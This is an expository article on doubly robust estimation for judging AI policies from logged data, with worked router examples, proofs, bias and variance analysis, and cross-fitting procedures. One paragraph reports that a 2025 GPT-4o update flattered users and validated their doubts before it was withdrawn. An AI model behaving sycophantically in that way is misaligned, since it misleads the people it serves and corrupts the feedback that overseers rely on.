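# Doubly robust estimation for evaluating AI policies when models are misspecified

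## Judging an AI policy from data that another policy produced

Doubly robust estimation is a method for estimating an average when some data is missing. In AI, its main use is to judge one system from the records of another, which is called off-policy evaluation. The method combines a model of outcomes with a model of how the records were produced, and it converges to the right answer if either model is correct.

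Suppose a company's assistant sends each question to either a small, cheap language model or a large, expensive one, and users rate the answers. The company is considering sending every question to the large model and wants to know how users would have rated that assistant. It could test the change on live users, but *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) points out that such tests are often costly and risky, and the company already has a log. The numbers in the log below are invented, and we assume for now that every user leaves a rating.

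| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 easy questions | 6,300 answers, 80% liked | 700 answers, 90% liked |
| 3,000 hard questions | 600 answers, 30% liked | 2,400 answers, 60% liked |

The large model did better than the small one on both easy and hard questions. Users liked 67% of its answers overall, compared with 76% of the small model's, only because the company's router sent it most of the hard questions. Those averages make the change look like a mistake. If the large model had answered all 10,000 questions, users would have liked its answers to about 90% of the 7,000 easy ones and 60% of the 3,000 hard ones, or 81% overall.

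Real logs also lack ratings for most answers. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a coding assistant inside Google and found ratings on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The few users who leave ratings may not resemble the rest. For example, if satisfied users rate one answer in a hundred and dissatisfied users rate three in a hundred, an assistant that satisfies 81% of its users will find that only 59% of its ratings are positive.

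Meng (2022), in *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”*, gives an exact identity for this kind of error. With $N$ answers, of which users rated $n$,

$$\bar Y_{\text{rated}}-\bar Y_{\text{all}}=\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\;\sigma ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of satisfaction over all the answers and $\rho$ is the correlation between being satisfied and leaving a rating. In the example $\rho$ is only about −0.07, and the error is 22 percentage points. The square root depends on the fraction of answers with ratings and hardly at all on their number, so ten times the traffic at the same rating rate leaves the error where it was while making the average look far more precise.

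The size of the error in practice is harder to determine. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a production system with 34% approval among raters and a "true" quality of 83%, but the second figure comes from a correction method. In their controlled test with simulated biases, the plain average was off by 25 to 43 points. The ratings also don't show the direction of the error. Among users of Anthropic's Claude who pressed a thumb button, 75.7% pressed thumbs-up in October 2024 and 73.4% in November, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which treats these users as a self-selected group. Satisfaction among other users could be higher or lower.

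### Policies, values and potential outcomes

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. A language model is a policy whose actions are responses, and a router is a policy whose actions are choices of model. The router that produced the company's log is the logging policy, $\pi_0$, and the proposal to use the large model everywhere is the target policy, $\pi$. Logged data are records of situations, the actions the logging policy took in them, and any outcomes that were observed.

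Write $X$ for the situation, meaning the question and anything else on record about it, $A$ for the action taken, and $Y(a)$ for the rating that the user would give if the assistant took action $a$. Statisticians call $Y(a)$ a potential outcome. There is one for every action, and the log contains at most one of them. The value of the target policy is the average rating it would earn:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid X)\,Y(a)\Big].$$

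Value in this sense is only as good as the rating, and no estimation method can correct for a rating that measures the wrong thing. Before launching an update to GPT‑4o in April 2025, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage looked favourable. But the update flattered people and validated their doubts, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after launch (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

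The company's log has two sorts of hole in it, untried actions and unrated answers, and mathematically they are one. Let $O_a$ equal 1 if the assistant took action $a$ and the user rated the result, and 0 otherwise. Whenever $O_a=0$, $Y(a)$ is missing, and the algebra is the same whether the router or the user's silence was to blame. The probability of having it on record is

$$e(x,a)=P(O_a=1\mid X=x)=\pi_0(a\mid x)\;s(x,a),$$

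where $s(x,a)$ is the chance that a user in situation $x$ rates answer $a$. Each of these is a propensity: the probability that a policy took an action, or that an outcome reached the record, given the situation.

Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, note that any method for estimating a mean with missing values can also estimate the mean of each potential outcome, one action at a time. Ding and Li (2017), in *Causal Inference*, explain the correspondence with missing data for a binary treatment. The treatment indicator $W$ shows whether $Y(1)$ is observed, and $1-W$ shows whether $Y(0)$ is. Because the two sum to one, at least half the potential outcomes are missing by design. According to *Causal inference amid missingness-specific independencies and mechanism shifts* (2025), researchers have also spent the past decade recasting missing-data problems as causal ones.

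The analogy is limited because an ordinary table with gaps usually has some rows that show both of any two variables, while no row of a log shows both $Y(\text{small})$ and $Y(\text{large})$. The data therefore carry no information about how the two are related. The company can estimate average ratings under each policy, but it cannot learn from the log alone exactly what share of its users the change would make worse off.

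### What the world must be like, and what a model must be like

An analyst can recover $V(\pi)$ from such a log if three conditions hold. In addition, the recorded rating must be the potential outcome of the action taken, $Y=Y(A)$, and must not depend on the answers other users received.

There must be no hidden common cause of the action and the outcome, or of the rating decision and the outcome. Among cases that look alike in the record, having the outcome must be unrelated to what the outcome is:

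$$P(O_a=1\mid X,\,Y(a))=P(O_a=1\mid X).$$

The missing-data literature calls this condition "missing at random". The company can guarantee it for the router's half of the propensity, provided that the router chose by known probabilities and used only information that the log retains, but cannot guarantee it for the users' half. If annoyance itself prompts people to click, the condition fails. The company cannot detect this failure from the counts because, as Morandi and Viswanathan show, many combinations of true quality, rating rate among satisfied users and rating rate among dissatisfied users produce the same numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down within a topic.

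There must be overlap. Whatever the target policy may do had some chance of appearing in the data:

$$e(x,a)>0\quad\text{whenever}\quad \pi(a\mid x)>0 .$$

If a router never sent easy questions, which make up 70% of the company's traffic, to the large model, the company could only guess how well that model would answer them.

And outcomes must behave in use as they behaved in the data:

$$P_{\text{log}}(Y(a)\mid X)=P_{\text{use}}(Y(a)\mid X).$$

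Judging a new policy from logged data assumes that an action in a given situation leads to the same distribution of outcomes as when the data were logged. This assumption would fail if users got used to better answers and started rating more harshly. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) makes a stronger assumption, that a single fixed distribution generates both situations and outcomes. If only the mix of situations changes, the analyst can average over the new mix, as long as the log covers it.

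None of this mentions a statistical model. Under these conditions the value has two exact expressions in terms of things the log can show. Bang and Robins (2005), in *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models*, give the pair for a single mean, and for a policy they become

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid X)\,m(X,a)\Big]=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid X)\,\frac{O_a\,Y}{e(X,a)}\Big],$$

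where $m(x,a)$ is the average rating among rated cases with situation $x$ and action $a$. The two agree because, for a given situation, $O_aY$ averages $e(X,a)\,m(X,a)$, and the division cancels the propensity.

When there are only two kinds of question and two models, an analyst can find $m$ and $e$ by counting. Bang and Robins had in mind medical studies with 500 to 2,000 patients and 50 to 100 recorded variables, where almost no two patients match. Matches are even rarer among prompts to a language model. The analyst therefore has to assume some form for $m$ or $e$ and fit it, which is a separate requirement from the conditions above. Statisticians call such a fitted model a nuisance model because it is needed for the estimate but is not of interest in itself. A model of $m$ is called an outcome model, and a model of $e$, or of either of its factors, is called a propensity model. A nuisance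 model is misspecified if it stays wrong however much data is used to fit it.

In the router example, difficulty is a hidden common cause if the log records neither difficulty nor a proxy for it, and no choice of model will correct the estimate. If the log records difficulty but the analyst's model omits it, the model is misspecified, which a better model would fix.

### Predicting the outcomes or reweighting them

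Each of the two expressions for the value gives an estimator. The direct method fits an outcome model $\hat m$ and averages its predictions for what the target policy would do in the $n$ logged situations:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat m(x_i,a).$$

When the actions are whole responses, there are too many to sum over. Xiang and colleagues instead draw responses from the new model and average the scores that a language model judge gives them.

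Inverse propensity weighting, or IPW, does without an outcome model. It keeps the recorded ratings and counts each one in proportion to how under-represented its kind is:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\cdot\frac{r_i\,y_i}{\hat s(x_i,a_i)},$$

with $r_i=1$ if the user left a rating and 0 otherwise. The first fraction is the importance weight, the target policy's probability of the action divided by the logging policy's.

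With a rating from every user, both methods estimate an approval rate of 81% from the company's log. The direct method predicts 90% for easy questions and 60% for hard ones. IPW gives each easy question that went to the large model a weight of 10, because the router sent one in ten there, and each hard one a weight of 1.25. If the analyst ignores difficulty, both methods return the misleading plain average of 67%, because the outcome model uses one approval rate for all questions sent to the large model and the propensity model uses one routing rate of 31%.

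The direct method is prone to bias. Its outcome model is fit to data from the logging policy, so, as Dudík and colleagues observe, it may predict poorly for actions the target policy often takes, even if it is accurate for actions that policy seldom takes. Kang and Schafer describe the same problem as extrapolation. The bias is not visible in the formula, and the estimate usually looks stable because it doesn't use large weights.

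IPW's weakness is high variance. If the router had sent only one in a hundred easy questions to the large model, 70 ratings would have to represent all 7,000 easy questions, and changing a single rating would move the estimate by one percentage point. Sparse feedback makes the variance much worse. At the 0.6% rating rate of Google's coding assistant, the 700 easy questions in the table would yield about four ratings.

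Which weakness matters more depends on whether the analyst knows the propensities. Dudík and colleagues turned nine public classification datasets into logs by drawing each action uniformly at random. IPW used the exact probabilities and was unbiased, while the direct method with a linear outcome model was far off. Kang and Schafer, in simulations with missing outcomes, had to estimate the propensities. They fitted a wrong propensity model that looked reasonable, with predictions that correlated at about 0.9 with the correct model's on the logit scale, yet IPW's error grew when the sample increased from 200 cases to 1,000. The company knows how its router behaved but can only guess at what makes its users click.

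### Outcomes that come as comparisons

Much feedback on language models takes the form of a choice between two responses to the same prompt. The model that generated the compared responses is the reference policy. Developers commonly turn the choices into a score with an equation that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952. If $r(x,a)$ is the score, or reward, of response $a$ to prompt $x$, the Bradley–Terry model puts the probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ at

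$$P(a\succ b\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)}+e^{r(x,b)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}.$$

A reward model is a network that predicts $r$, which makes it an outcome model in the terms used here. Developers usually fit it by maximizing the probability of the recorded choices. They then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

The equation depends only on differences in reward. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference, so comparisons can rank policies without determining their absolute quality. The equation also assumes a specific relationship between rewards and preferences, which raters may not follow. A reward gap of 1 means a 73% preference. If raters prefer $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$ at that rate, the equation implies that they prefer $a$ to $c$ 88% of the time. If they don't, the reward model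 is misspecified, even if the company collected its comparisons perfectly.

Pairwise comparisons need the conditions on the data as much as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) states some of these conditions for preference data and gives an example where they fail because a user's unrecorded expertise affects both which texts the user compares and which one the user prefers.

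### From survey offices to machine learning

Survey statisticians faced this problem first. They want to estimate a population average from a sample's answers, and they know something about everyone in the population, such as age or region. In 1976, Claes Cassel, Carl-Erik Särndal and Jan Wretman proposed combining a regression with weights based on the sampling probabilities. Rosén (2000), in *Generalized Regression Estimation and Pareto πps*, calls this work the "embryo" of the generalized regression estimator. Survey software packages now include that estimator, and it is valid in large samples even if the regression is wrong, according to *Sample survey theory and methods*. However, this guarantee covers errors in the regression only. In the comments under *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post on the estimator, readers discuss a 1998 treatment that appears to take the sampling probabilities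 as known, which leaves open what happens when the regression is right and the probabilities are wrong.

Medical statisticians seldom know why a patient's data are missing. *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed* (Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao, 1994) introduced a class of weighted estimators, now called augmented IPW, for such data. Bang and Robins credit Daniel Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins with first showing, in 1999, that an estimator of this type stays consistent if either model is correct. Bang and Robins extended the approach to data collected over time, in a form that ordinary regression software could run, and argued for its routine use. Dudík and colleagues brought it to policy evaluation in machine learning in 2011, after others had used it to measure the effects of new features in internet advertising. Their estimator adds a weighted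 average of the outcome model's errors to the direct method's estimate, a form they credited to the 1976 survey paper. Because accurate models of either kind are rare in practice, they analysed the estimator's bias and variance without assuming that either model was correct.

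## How the doubly robust estimator works and why one correct model is enough

The doubly robust (DR) estimator takes the direct method's prediction and corrects it with the outcome model's errors on the recorded ratings. If every user leaves a rating, the formula is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat m(x_i,a)+\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\big(y_i-\hat m(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

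The inner sum is the average rating that the outcome model predicts for the target policy in situation $x_i$. We can compute it for every row of the log, whichever action the logging policy took. The difference $y_i-\hat m(x_i,a_i)$ is the outcome model's error on the logged action, the only one with a known rating. The fraction multiplying it is the importance weight, which scales the errors to represent the actions the target policy would take. If the target policy would never take the logged action, the weight is zero and the prediction is left uncorrected.

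When some users leave no rating, the analyst multiplies the weight by $r_i/\hat s(x_i,a_i)$, as in IPW. An unrated row then has no correction, but its prediction still counts toward the estimate.

IPW and the direct method are both special cases of the doubly robust estimator. If $\hat m$ is zero everywhere, each error is the rating itself, which leaves IPW. If all the weights are zero, only the predictions remain, which is the direct method. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2014) uses these substitutions to get the bias and variance of all three methods from one calculation.

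The same formula can also start from IPW. Writing $w_i$ for the weight on row $i$,

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\hat V_{\text{IPW}}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat m(x_i,a)-w_i\,\hat m(x_i,a_i)\Big].$$

Inside the bracket, the estimator adds the outcome model's prediction for the target policy and subtracts a weighted prediction for the action the logging policy took. If the weights are right, these two terms cancel on average, however inaccurate the predictions are.

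### A worked example

Suppose half of an assistant's prompts are easy and half are hard. The developer wants to know how users would rate the assistant if it always answered in style B. The logging policy used B with probability 0.8 on easy prompts and 0.3 on hard ones, and used style A the rest of the time. Users rate each answer 1 if they like it and 0 if they don't. B's true mean ratings are 0.9 on easy prompts and 0.3 on hard ones, so the value of always using B is 0.6.

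Both of the developer's models are wrong. The outcome model, perhaps fitted only to easy prompts, predicts 0.9 for B on both easy and hard prompts. The propensity model is correct for easy prompts but gives B a probability of 0.1 on hard prompts, perhaps because it comes from an old configuration file.

If a log of 1,000 prompts matches these probabilities exactly, it contains 400 B answers to easy prompts, of which users liked 360, and 150 B answers to hard prompts, of which they liked 45. The direct method averages the predictions and returns 0.9. IPW with the wrong propensities counts each like on an easy prompt 1.25 times and each like on a hard prompt 10 times, although the correct weight for hard prompts is 3.33. That makes 450 + 450 likes in 1,000 prompts, so IPW also returns 0.9. Both estimates are 0.3 above the true value of 0.6.

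The next case combines the wrong outcome model with the true propensities. On easy prompts, the outcome model makes no error on average. On hard prompts, it predicted 135 likes for the 150 B answers, but they received only 45, a shortfall of 90. Dividing by the propensity of 0.3 gives a shortfall of 300 over all 500 hard prompts. The predictions added up to 900 likes, so the corrected total is 600, and the DR estimate is 0.6.

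When the outcome model is correct but the propensities are wrong, the predictions add up to 600 likes before the correction. The model predicts 45 likes for the 150 B answers to hard prompts, and they received 45. Their errors sum to zero, so multiplying them by the wrong weight of ten still gives a correction of zero, and the estimate stays at 0.6.

| Outcome model | Propensity model | Direct method | IPW | DR |
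|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| wrong | right | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| right | wrong | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

A single row's contribution can fall outside the range of possible ratings even when the average is right. With the wrong outcome model and the true propensities, a hard prompt that the assistant answered in style A contributes its prediction, 0.9. A hard prompt answered in style B contributes $0.9+0.1/0.3\approx1.23$ if the user liked the answer and $0.9-0.9/0.3=-2.1$ if the user disliked it. These three cases make up 70%, 9% and 21% of hard prompts, and their weighted average is exactly 0.3. In a small sample, the overall estimate can also fall outside the range of possible ratings, as Kennedy (2022) warns in *Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning*.

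### The proof

Treat $\hat m$ and $\hat e$ as fixed functions, which is legitimate if the analyst fitted them on other data. As before, $O_a=1$ if the assistant took action $a$ and the user rated it, $e(x,a)$ is the probability of that, and $m(x,a)$ is the average rating among such cases. One row of the log contributes

$$\hat\psi=\sum_a\pi(a\mid X)\Big[\hat m(X,a)+\frac{O_a}{\hat e(X,a)}\big(Y-\hat m(X,a)\big)\Big].$$

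Only the action that the assistant took can have $O_a=1$, so this is the same quantity as in the formula above. Fix the situation $X$ and average over everything else. By the definition of $m$, the average of $O_aY$ is $e\,m$. Since $\hat m$ depends only on the situation and the action, the average of $O_a\hat m$ is $e\,\hat m$. Subtracting one from the other and dividing by $\hat e$ gives

$$\mathbb E[\hat\psi\mid X]=\sum_a\pi(a\mid X)\Big[\hat m(X,a)+\frac{e(X,a)}{\hat e(X,a)}\big(m(X,a)-\hat m(X,a)\big)\Big].$$

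Suppose the outcome model is right, so $\hat m=m$. Then $m-\hat m=0$, the correction disappears whatever positive number $\hat e$ is, and

$$\mathbb E[\hat\psi\mid X]=\sum_a\pi(a\mid X)\,m(X,a).$$

Suppose instead that the propensity model is right, so $\hat e=e$. The ratio is 1, and

$$\mathbb E[\hat\psi\mid X]=\sum_a\pi(a\mid X)\big[\hat m(X,a)+m(X,a)-\hat m(X,a)\big]=\sum_a\pi(a\mid X)\,m(X,a).$$

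In both cases, averaging over situations gives $\mathbb E\big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid X)\,m(X,a)\big]$, which is the direct expression for $V(\pi)$. By the law of large numbers, the average over independent rows converges to $V(\pi)$ as the number of rows grows.

"Right" here means right on average for each situation and action. An outcome model can be right in this sense and still predict individual ratings badly, because two users may rate the same answer differently.

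The last step, from the average of $m$ to the value of the policy, relies on the conditions on the data, and no model can replace them. With a hidden common cause, the estimate can converge to the wrong number even if both nuisance models fit the logged data perfectly. Overlap fails where the logging policy never took an action. There, $O_a$ is always zero, so there is no correction and the estimate depends entirely on the outcome model's predictions.

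Bang and Robins tested the result on 1,000 simulated samples of 500 cases each, with a true mean of 1. IPW was off by 0.31 on average when the propensity model was wrong, and the direct method was off by 0.36 when the outcome model was wrong. Their DR estimator was off by 0.02 when only the outcome model was wrong and by less than 0.01 when only the propensity model was. They computed it by adding $1/\hat e$ to the outcome regression as an extra predictor. Fitting that regression forces the weighted errors to sum to zero, so the analyst can just average the new predictions.

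In a simulation, the researcher decides which model is wrong and how. Musambi and Fokoué (2026), in *Cross-Fitted Doubly Robust Estimation with Student-t Outcome Engines*, came closer to practice by using records of 1,485 rounds of drug treatment for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They kept the real background data and the health zones' real choices between two drug packages, and simulated only the outcomes, with a true effect of 5 percentage points. Their outcome model had the right form because they generated the outcomes from it, but their propensity model might not have fitted the zones' choices. IPW was off by 1.05 points on average and the DR estimator by 0.05.

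### The exact bias

The proof also shows what happens when neither model is exactly right. For a policy that always takes one action, such as answering in style B, the sum over actions has a single term. Dropping the action from the notation and subtracting the true mean $m(X)$ gives

$$\mathbb E[\hat\psi\mid X]-m=\hat m-m-\frac{e}{\hat e}(\hat m-m)=(\hat m-m)\Big(1-\frac{e}{\hat e}\Big),$$

and averaging over situations gives the bias of the DR estimator:

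$$\text{bias}=\mathbb E\Big[(\hat m-m)\Big(1-\frac{e}{\hat e}\Big)\Big].$$

The direct method's bias is $\mathbb E[\hat m-m]$, without the factor $1-e/\hat e$. The bias of IPW is $-\mathbb E[m(1-e/\hat e)]$, which contains all of $m$, whereas the DR estimator's bias contains only the outcome model's error, $\hat m-m$. For a policy that varies its actions, the DR bias includes the same product for each action, weighted by $\pi(a\mid X)$.

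This is the product bias, a name that Testa, Chiaromonte and Roeder (2026), in *Rescuing double robustness*, list among several in use. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the root-mean-square sizes, bounds it:

$$|\text{bias}|\le\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[(\hat m-m)^2\big]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E\Big[\Big(1-\frac{e}{\hat e}\Big)^2\Big]}.$$

If the outcome model is typically off by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and $e/\hat e$ typically differs from 1 by 0.2, the doubly robust estimator's bias is at most 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, while the direct method's could be as large as 0.1. Because the errors multiply, each model's error can also shrink more slowly than the final estimate's as the amount of data grows, which matters for confidence intervals.

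The bound describes the worst case, in which the two models' errors are large for the same prompts and proportional to each other. The bias may be much smaller. Dudík and colleagues note that it is zero if, for each prompt and action that matters, at least one of the models is right, even if neither is right everywhere. For example, the bias is zero if the outcome model is right on easy prompts and the propensity model is right on hard ones.

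The second factor is a relative error, and it is larger in magnitude for an underestimate of the propensity than for an overestimate of the same size. If the true propensity is 0.3, an estimate of 0.5 makes $1-e/\hat e$ equal to 0.4, while an estimate of 0.1 makes it −2. Both estimates are off by 0.2, but the low one leaves in five times as much of the outcome model's error. The factor stays below 1 when the estimated propensity is too high, but its magnitude has no limit when the estimate is too low.

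Comparing two actions brings another complication. Suppose every answer has a rating and the assistant has only styles A and B, so that their propensities sum to one. Musambi and Fokoué write out the bias of the estimated difference between two such actions, which in this notation is

$$\mathbb E\Big[(\hat e_B-e_B)\Big(\frac{\hat m_B-m_B}{\hat e_B}+\frac{\hat m_A-m_A}{1-\hat e_B}\Big)\Big].$$

If the outcome model overrates both styles by the same amount, the direct method still gets the difference between them right, because the errors cancel. In the DR estimate, the two outcome errors have a plus sign between them, so they add up unless the propensities are right.

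The blog post *Double robustness* grants that a second chance at a correct model is worth little, since no model is exactly correct, but it gives two better reasons for using the method. First, the two models' biases multiply, so two fairly good models can produce a very good estimate. Second, the models draw on different kinds of knowledge. At the company with the router, engineers know how it chose between models, while the people who read users' complaints know what makes an answer good. Neither group could easily do the other's job, and the estimator can use what both know.

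### Efficiency when both models are right

Reducing bias would be less attractive if it made the estimate much noisier. With both models right, and still for a policy that always takes one action, the variance of the DR estimate is $1/n$ times

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(m(X)\big)+\mathbb E\Big[\frac{\sigma^2(X)}{e(X)}\Big],$$

where $\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance of the ratings in situation $x$. The left-hand term comes from the luck of which prompts landed in the log. The other comes from differences between users who rate the same kind of answer, and it is large where the action was rare.

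No regular estimator has a lower variance in large samples, provided that the analyst assumes nothing about the shapes of $m$ and $e$. Kennedy derives this from the Cramér–Rao bound, the classical lower limit on the variance of an estimate when a single number about the world is unknown. Start from the true distribution of the data, $p$, and bend it slightly to $p(1+\varepsilon h)$, where $h$ is any function that averages zero and $\varepsilon$ is the unknown number. Let $\varphi=\psi-V$, where $\psi$ is a row's contribution with both models right. As $\varepsilon$ moves away from zero, the policy's value changes at the rate $\mathbb E[\varphi h]$, and each row carries information $\mathbb E[h^2]$ about $\varepsilon$. The Cramér–Rao bound for this problem, multiplied by $n$, is

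$$\frac{\big(\mathbb E[\varphi h]\big)^2}{\mathbb E[h^2]}\le\mathbb E[\varphi^2].$$

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz again, with equality when $h=\varphi$. An analyst who doesn't know the direction $h$ faces a problem at least as hard as the hardest case, $h=\varphi$, where the lower limit on the variance is exactly the variance of the DR estimator. Statisticians call this limit the semiparametric efficiency bound and $\varphi$ the efficient influence function.

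The word "regular" rules out estimators such as one that ignores the log and always returns 0.6, which has no variance and is exactly right in the example. Kallus and Uehara (2019) explain in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* that regular estimators are roughly those whose accuracy does not change when the world changes by an amount too small to detect. They add that the bound also covers irregular estimators if we judge each by its worst performance over such small changes.

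In the example with styles A and B, the bound is 0.496, which gives a standard error of 0.022 for 1,000 prompts. IPW with the true propensities has a variance of 0.703 and a standard error of 0.027. Its variance exceeds the bound by $\mathbb E[m^2(1-e)/e]$. When the propensities are right, the DR estimator's variance exceeds the bound by $\mathbb E[(\hat m-m)^2(1-e)/e]$, so even a rough outcome model helps if its errors are smaller than the ratings.

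A bad outcome model can make the DR estimator less precise than IPW. With the outcome model that predicts 0.9 for hard prompts, the DR variance is 0.916 and the standard error is 0.030, both higher than IPW's. Bang and Robins acknowledge this objection but think that outcome models are rarely bad enough for the loss of precision to be serious. In their simulation, the DR estimator with a wrong outcome model had a variance of 0.11, the same as IPW with the true propensity model. The DR variance was 0.04 when both models were right.

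The bound also doesn't rule out a better estimate from other methods. An analyst who knows that the outcome model has a particular simple form can use it in the direct method and might do better than the DR estimator. When Bang and Robins simulated a treatment effect, ordinary regression with the right form had a variance of 0.07, against 0.09 for their DR estimator. In exchange for the higher variance, the DR estimator gives protection against a wrong form, which put the regression estimate off by 1.56 on a true effect of 2.

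Once the outcome model is correct, fitting it with a more sophisticated method improves the DR estimate little. Musambi and Fokoué compared least squares with three outlier-resistant methods on simulated data with up to 20% of outcomes corrupted. The accuracy of the DR estimate hardly differed between the methods, because it is limited by the noise in the outcomes themselves. At 6% corruption, the typical error was 0.191 or 0.192 for all four methods.

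### Consistent, unbiased and accurate

Double robustness guarantees consistency, meaning that the estimate approaches the true value as the log grows. Unbiasedness means that, at a given sample size, estimates from many repeated logs would average to the true value. Neither property implies the other. The proof above gives unbiasedness only if $\hat m$ or $\hat e$ is exactly right. If a router's software recorded the probabilities it used and every answer has a rating, $\hat e$ is exactly right, and the DR estimate is unbiased with any outcome model fitted on other data. A propensity model fitted by the analyst is slightly off in any finite sample, even when its form is correct, so the estimate generally has a small bias that shrinks as the data grow.

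Accuracy depends on bias and variance together. The mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, and an estimator with some bias and little variance can beat an unbiased one. Testa and colleagues reran a well-known simulation by Kang and Schafer, in which the true mean is 210. In one of the settings the outcome model was wrong and the propensity model was right:

| | Bias, 200 cases | Typical error, 200 cases | Bias, 1,000 cases | Typical error, 1,000 cases |
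|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | −0.67 | 3.31 | −0.81 | 1.68 |
| IPW | −0.31 | 3.86 | −0.02 | 1.69 |
| DR | 0.16 | 3.45 | 0.03 | 1.64 |

The typical error is the root mean squared error. With 200 cases, the direct method was the most accurate of the three, even though its model was wrong and it had the most bias. With 1,000 cases, the DR estimator was the most accurate by a small margin. Its bias had nearly vanished, while the direct method's bias had not shrunk and would make up a growing share of its error in larger samples.

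The sample size at which the DR estimator becomes more accurate than the direct method depends on how wrong the outcome model is. In the example with styles A and B, suppose the outcome model overrates B by only 0.02 on every prompt and the propensities are right. The direct method then has a squared bias of 0.0004 and a variance of $0.09/n$, while the DR estimator has no bias and a variance of about $0.497/n$. The direct method is more accurate up to about 1,000 prompts. If the outcome model is off by 0.3 on average, as it was before, the DR estimator becomes more accurate at around ten prompts.

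Dudík and colleagues turned nine classification datasets into logs and found that the DR estimator was unbiased, like IPW, but had a lower typical error. They also prove a bound on the DR estimator's error that holds with high probability at any sample size. One part of the bound shrinks as the log grows. The other part is the size of the outcome model's error times the size of the propensity model's error, which more rows don't reduce unless the models also improve.

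## Fitting the two nuisance models and computing an interval

The proof of double robustness treats both nuisance models as fixed functions, but an analyst usually has to fit at least one of them to the log. The standard procedure never applies a model to the rows that it was fitted on:

1. Fix the quantity to be estimated. Write down the target policy, the population of situations and the outcome before fitting anything.
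2. Split the log at random into $K$ parts of about equal size, called folds.
3. For each fold $k$, fit the outcome model and the propensity model on all the other folds. Call the results $\hat m^{(-k)}$ and $\hat e^{(-k)}$.
4. Apply these models to each row $i$ in fold $k$ and compute its score,

$$\hat\psi_i=\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat m^{(-k)}(x_i,a)+\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)\,r_i}{\hat e^{(-k)}(x_i,a_i)}\big(y_i-\hat m^{(-k)}(x_i,a_i)\big).$$

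5. Average the scores over the whole log to get $\hat V$.
6. Divide the standard deviation of the scores by $\sqrt n$ to get the standard error. The 95% confidence interval is $\hat V\pm1.96$ standard errors.

Rotating the folds this way is called cross-fitting. If the analyst instead fitted the models on one half of the log and averaged only over the other half, the standard error would be about 1.4 times as large.

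Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) write in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* that five or ten folds work well in many settings. A small log may need more. The estimate also varies with the random split. When they estimated the effect of a hospital admission on medical spending from 404 observations, five random splits gave estimates between $3,204 and $3,486, a range of about 30% of the standard error. They recommend repeating the procedure with new splits and reporting the median estimate $\hat V_{\text{med}}$. Its standard error is the square root of the median of $\text{SE}_s^2+(\hat V_s-\hat V_{\text{med}})^2$ over the splits $s$, which accounts for the variation between splits.

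Rows from the same user need special care. If a user's conversations are spread over several folds, the models will have learned from that user before they score the user's other rows. Musambi and Fokoué met this problem with repeated treatment rounds in the same health zones. They kept each zone in a single fold and computed the standard error from zone totals. With $G$ users in place of zones, it is

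$$\text{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{\frac{G}{G-1}\sum_{g=1}^G\Big(\sum_{i\in g}(\hat\psi_i-\hat V)\Big)^2}.$$

In the extreme case where 1,000 users contribute ten rows each and all of a user's rows have the same score, the ordinary formula understates the standard error by a factor of about 3.2.

### Fitting and correcting on the same rows

The DR correction relies on the outcome model making the same kind of errors on the logged actions as it makes elsewhere. A flexible model can reproduce the ratings it was fitted on, which makes its errors on the logged actions smaller than its errors elsewhere.

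In the earlier example with answer styles A and B, the value of always using B was 0.6. The outcome model wrongly predicted 0.9 for B on hard prompts, and the true propensities corrected it. Suppose now that the model also reproduces the rating of every logged B answer. Its errors on those answers are then zero, so there is no correction even though the propensities are right. The 1,000 scores add up to 405 likes on the logged B answers plus 405 predicted likes for the prompts answered in style A, so the estimate is 0.81. With cross-fitting, the model would be checked against ratings it had not seen. It would predict 0.9 for the held-out hard prompts too, and the correction would bring the estimate back to 0.6.

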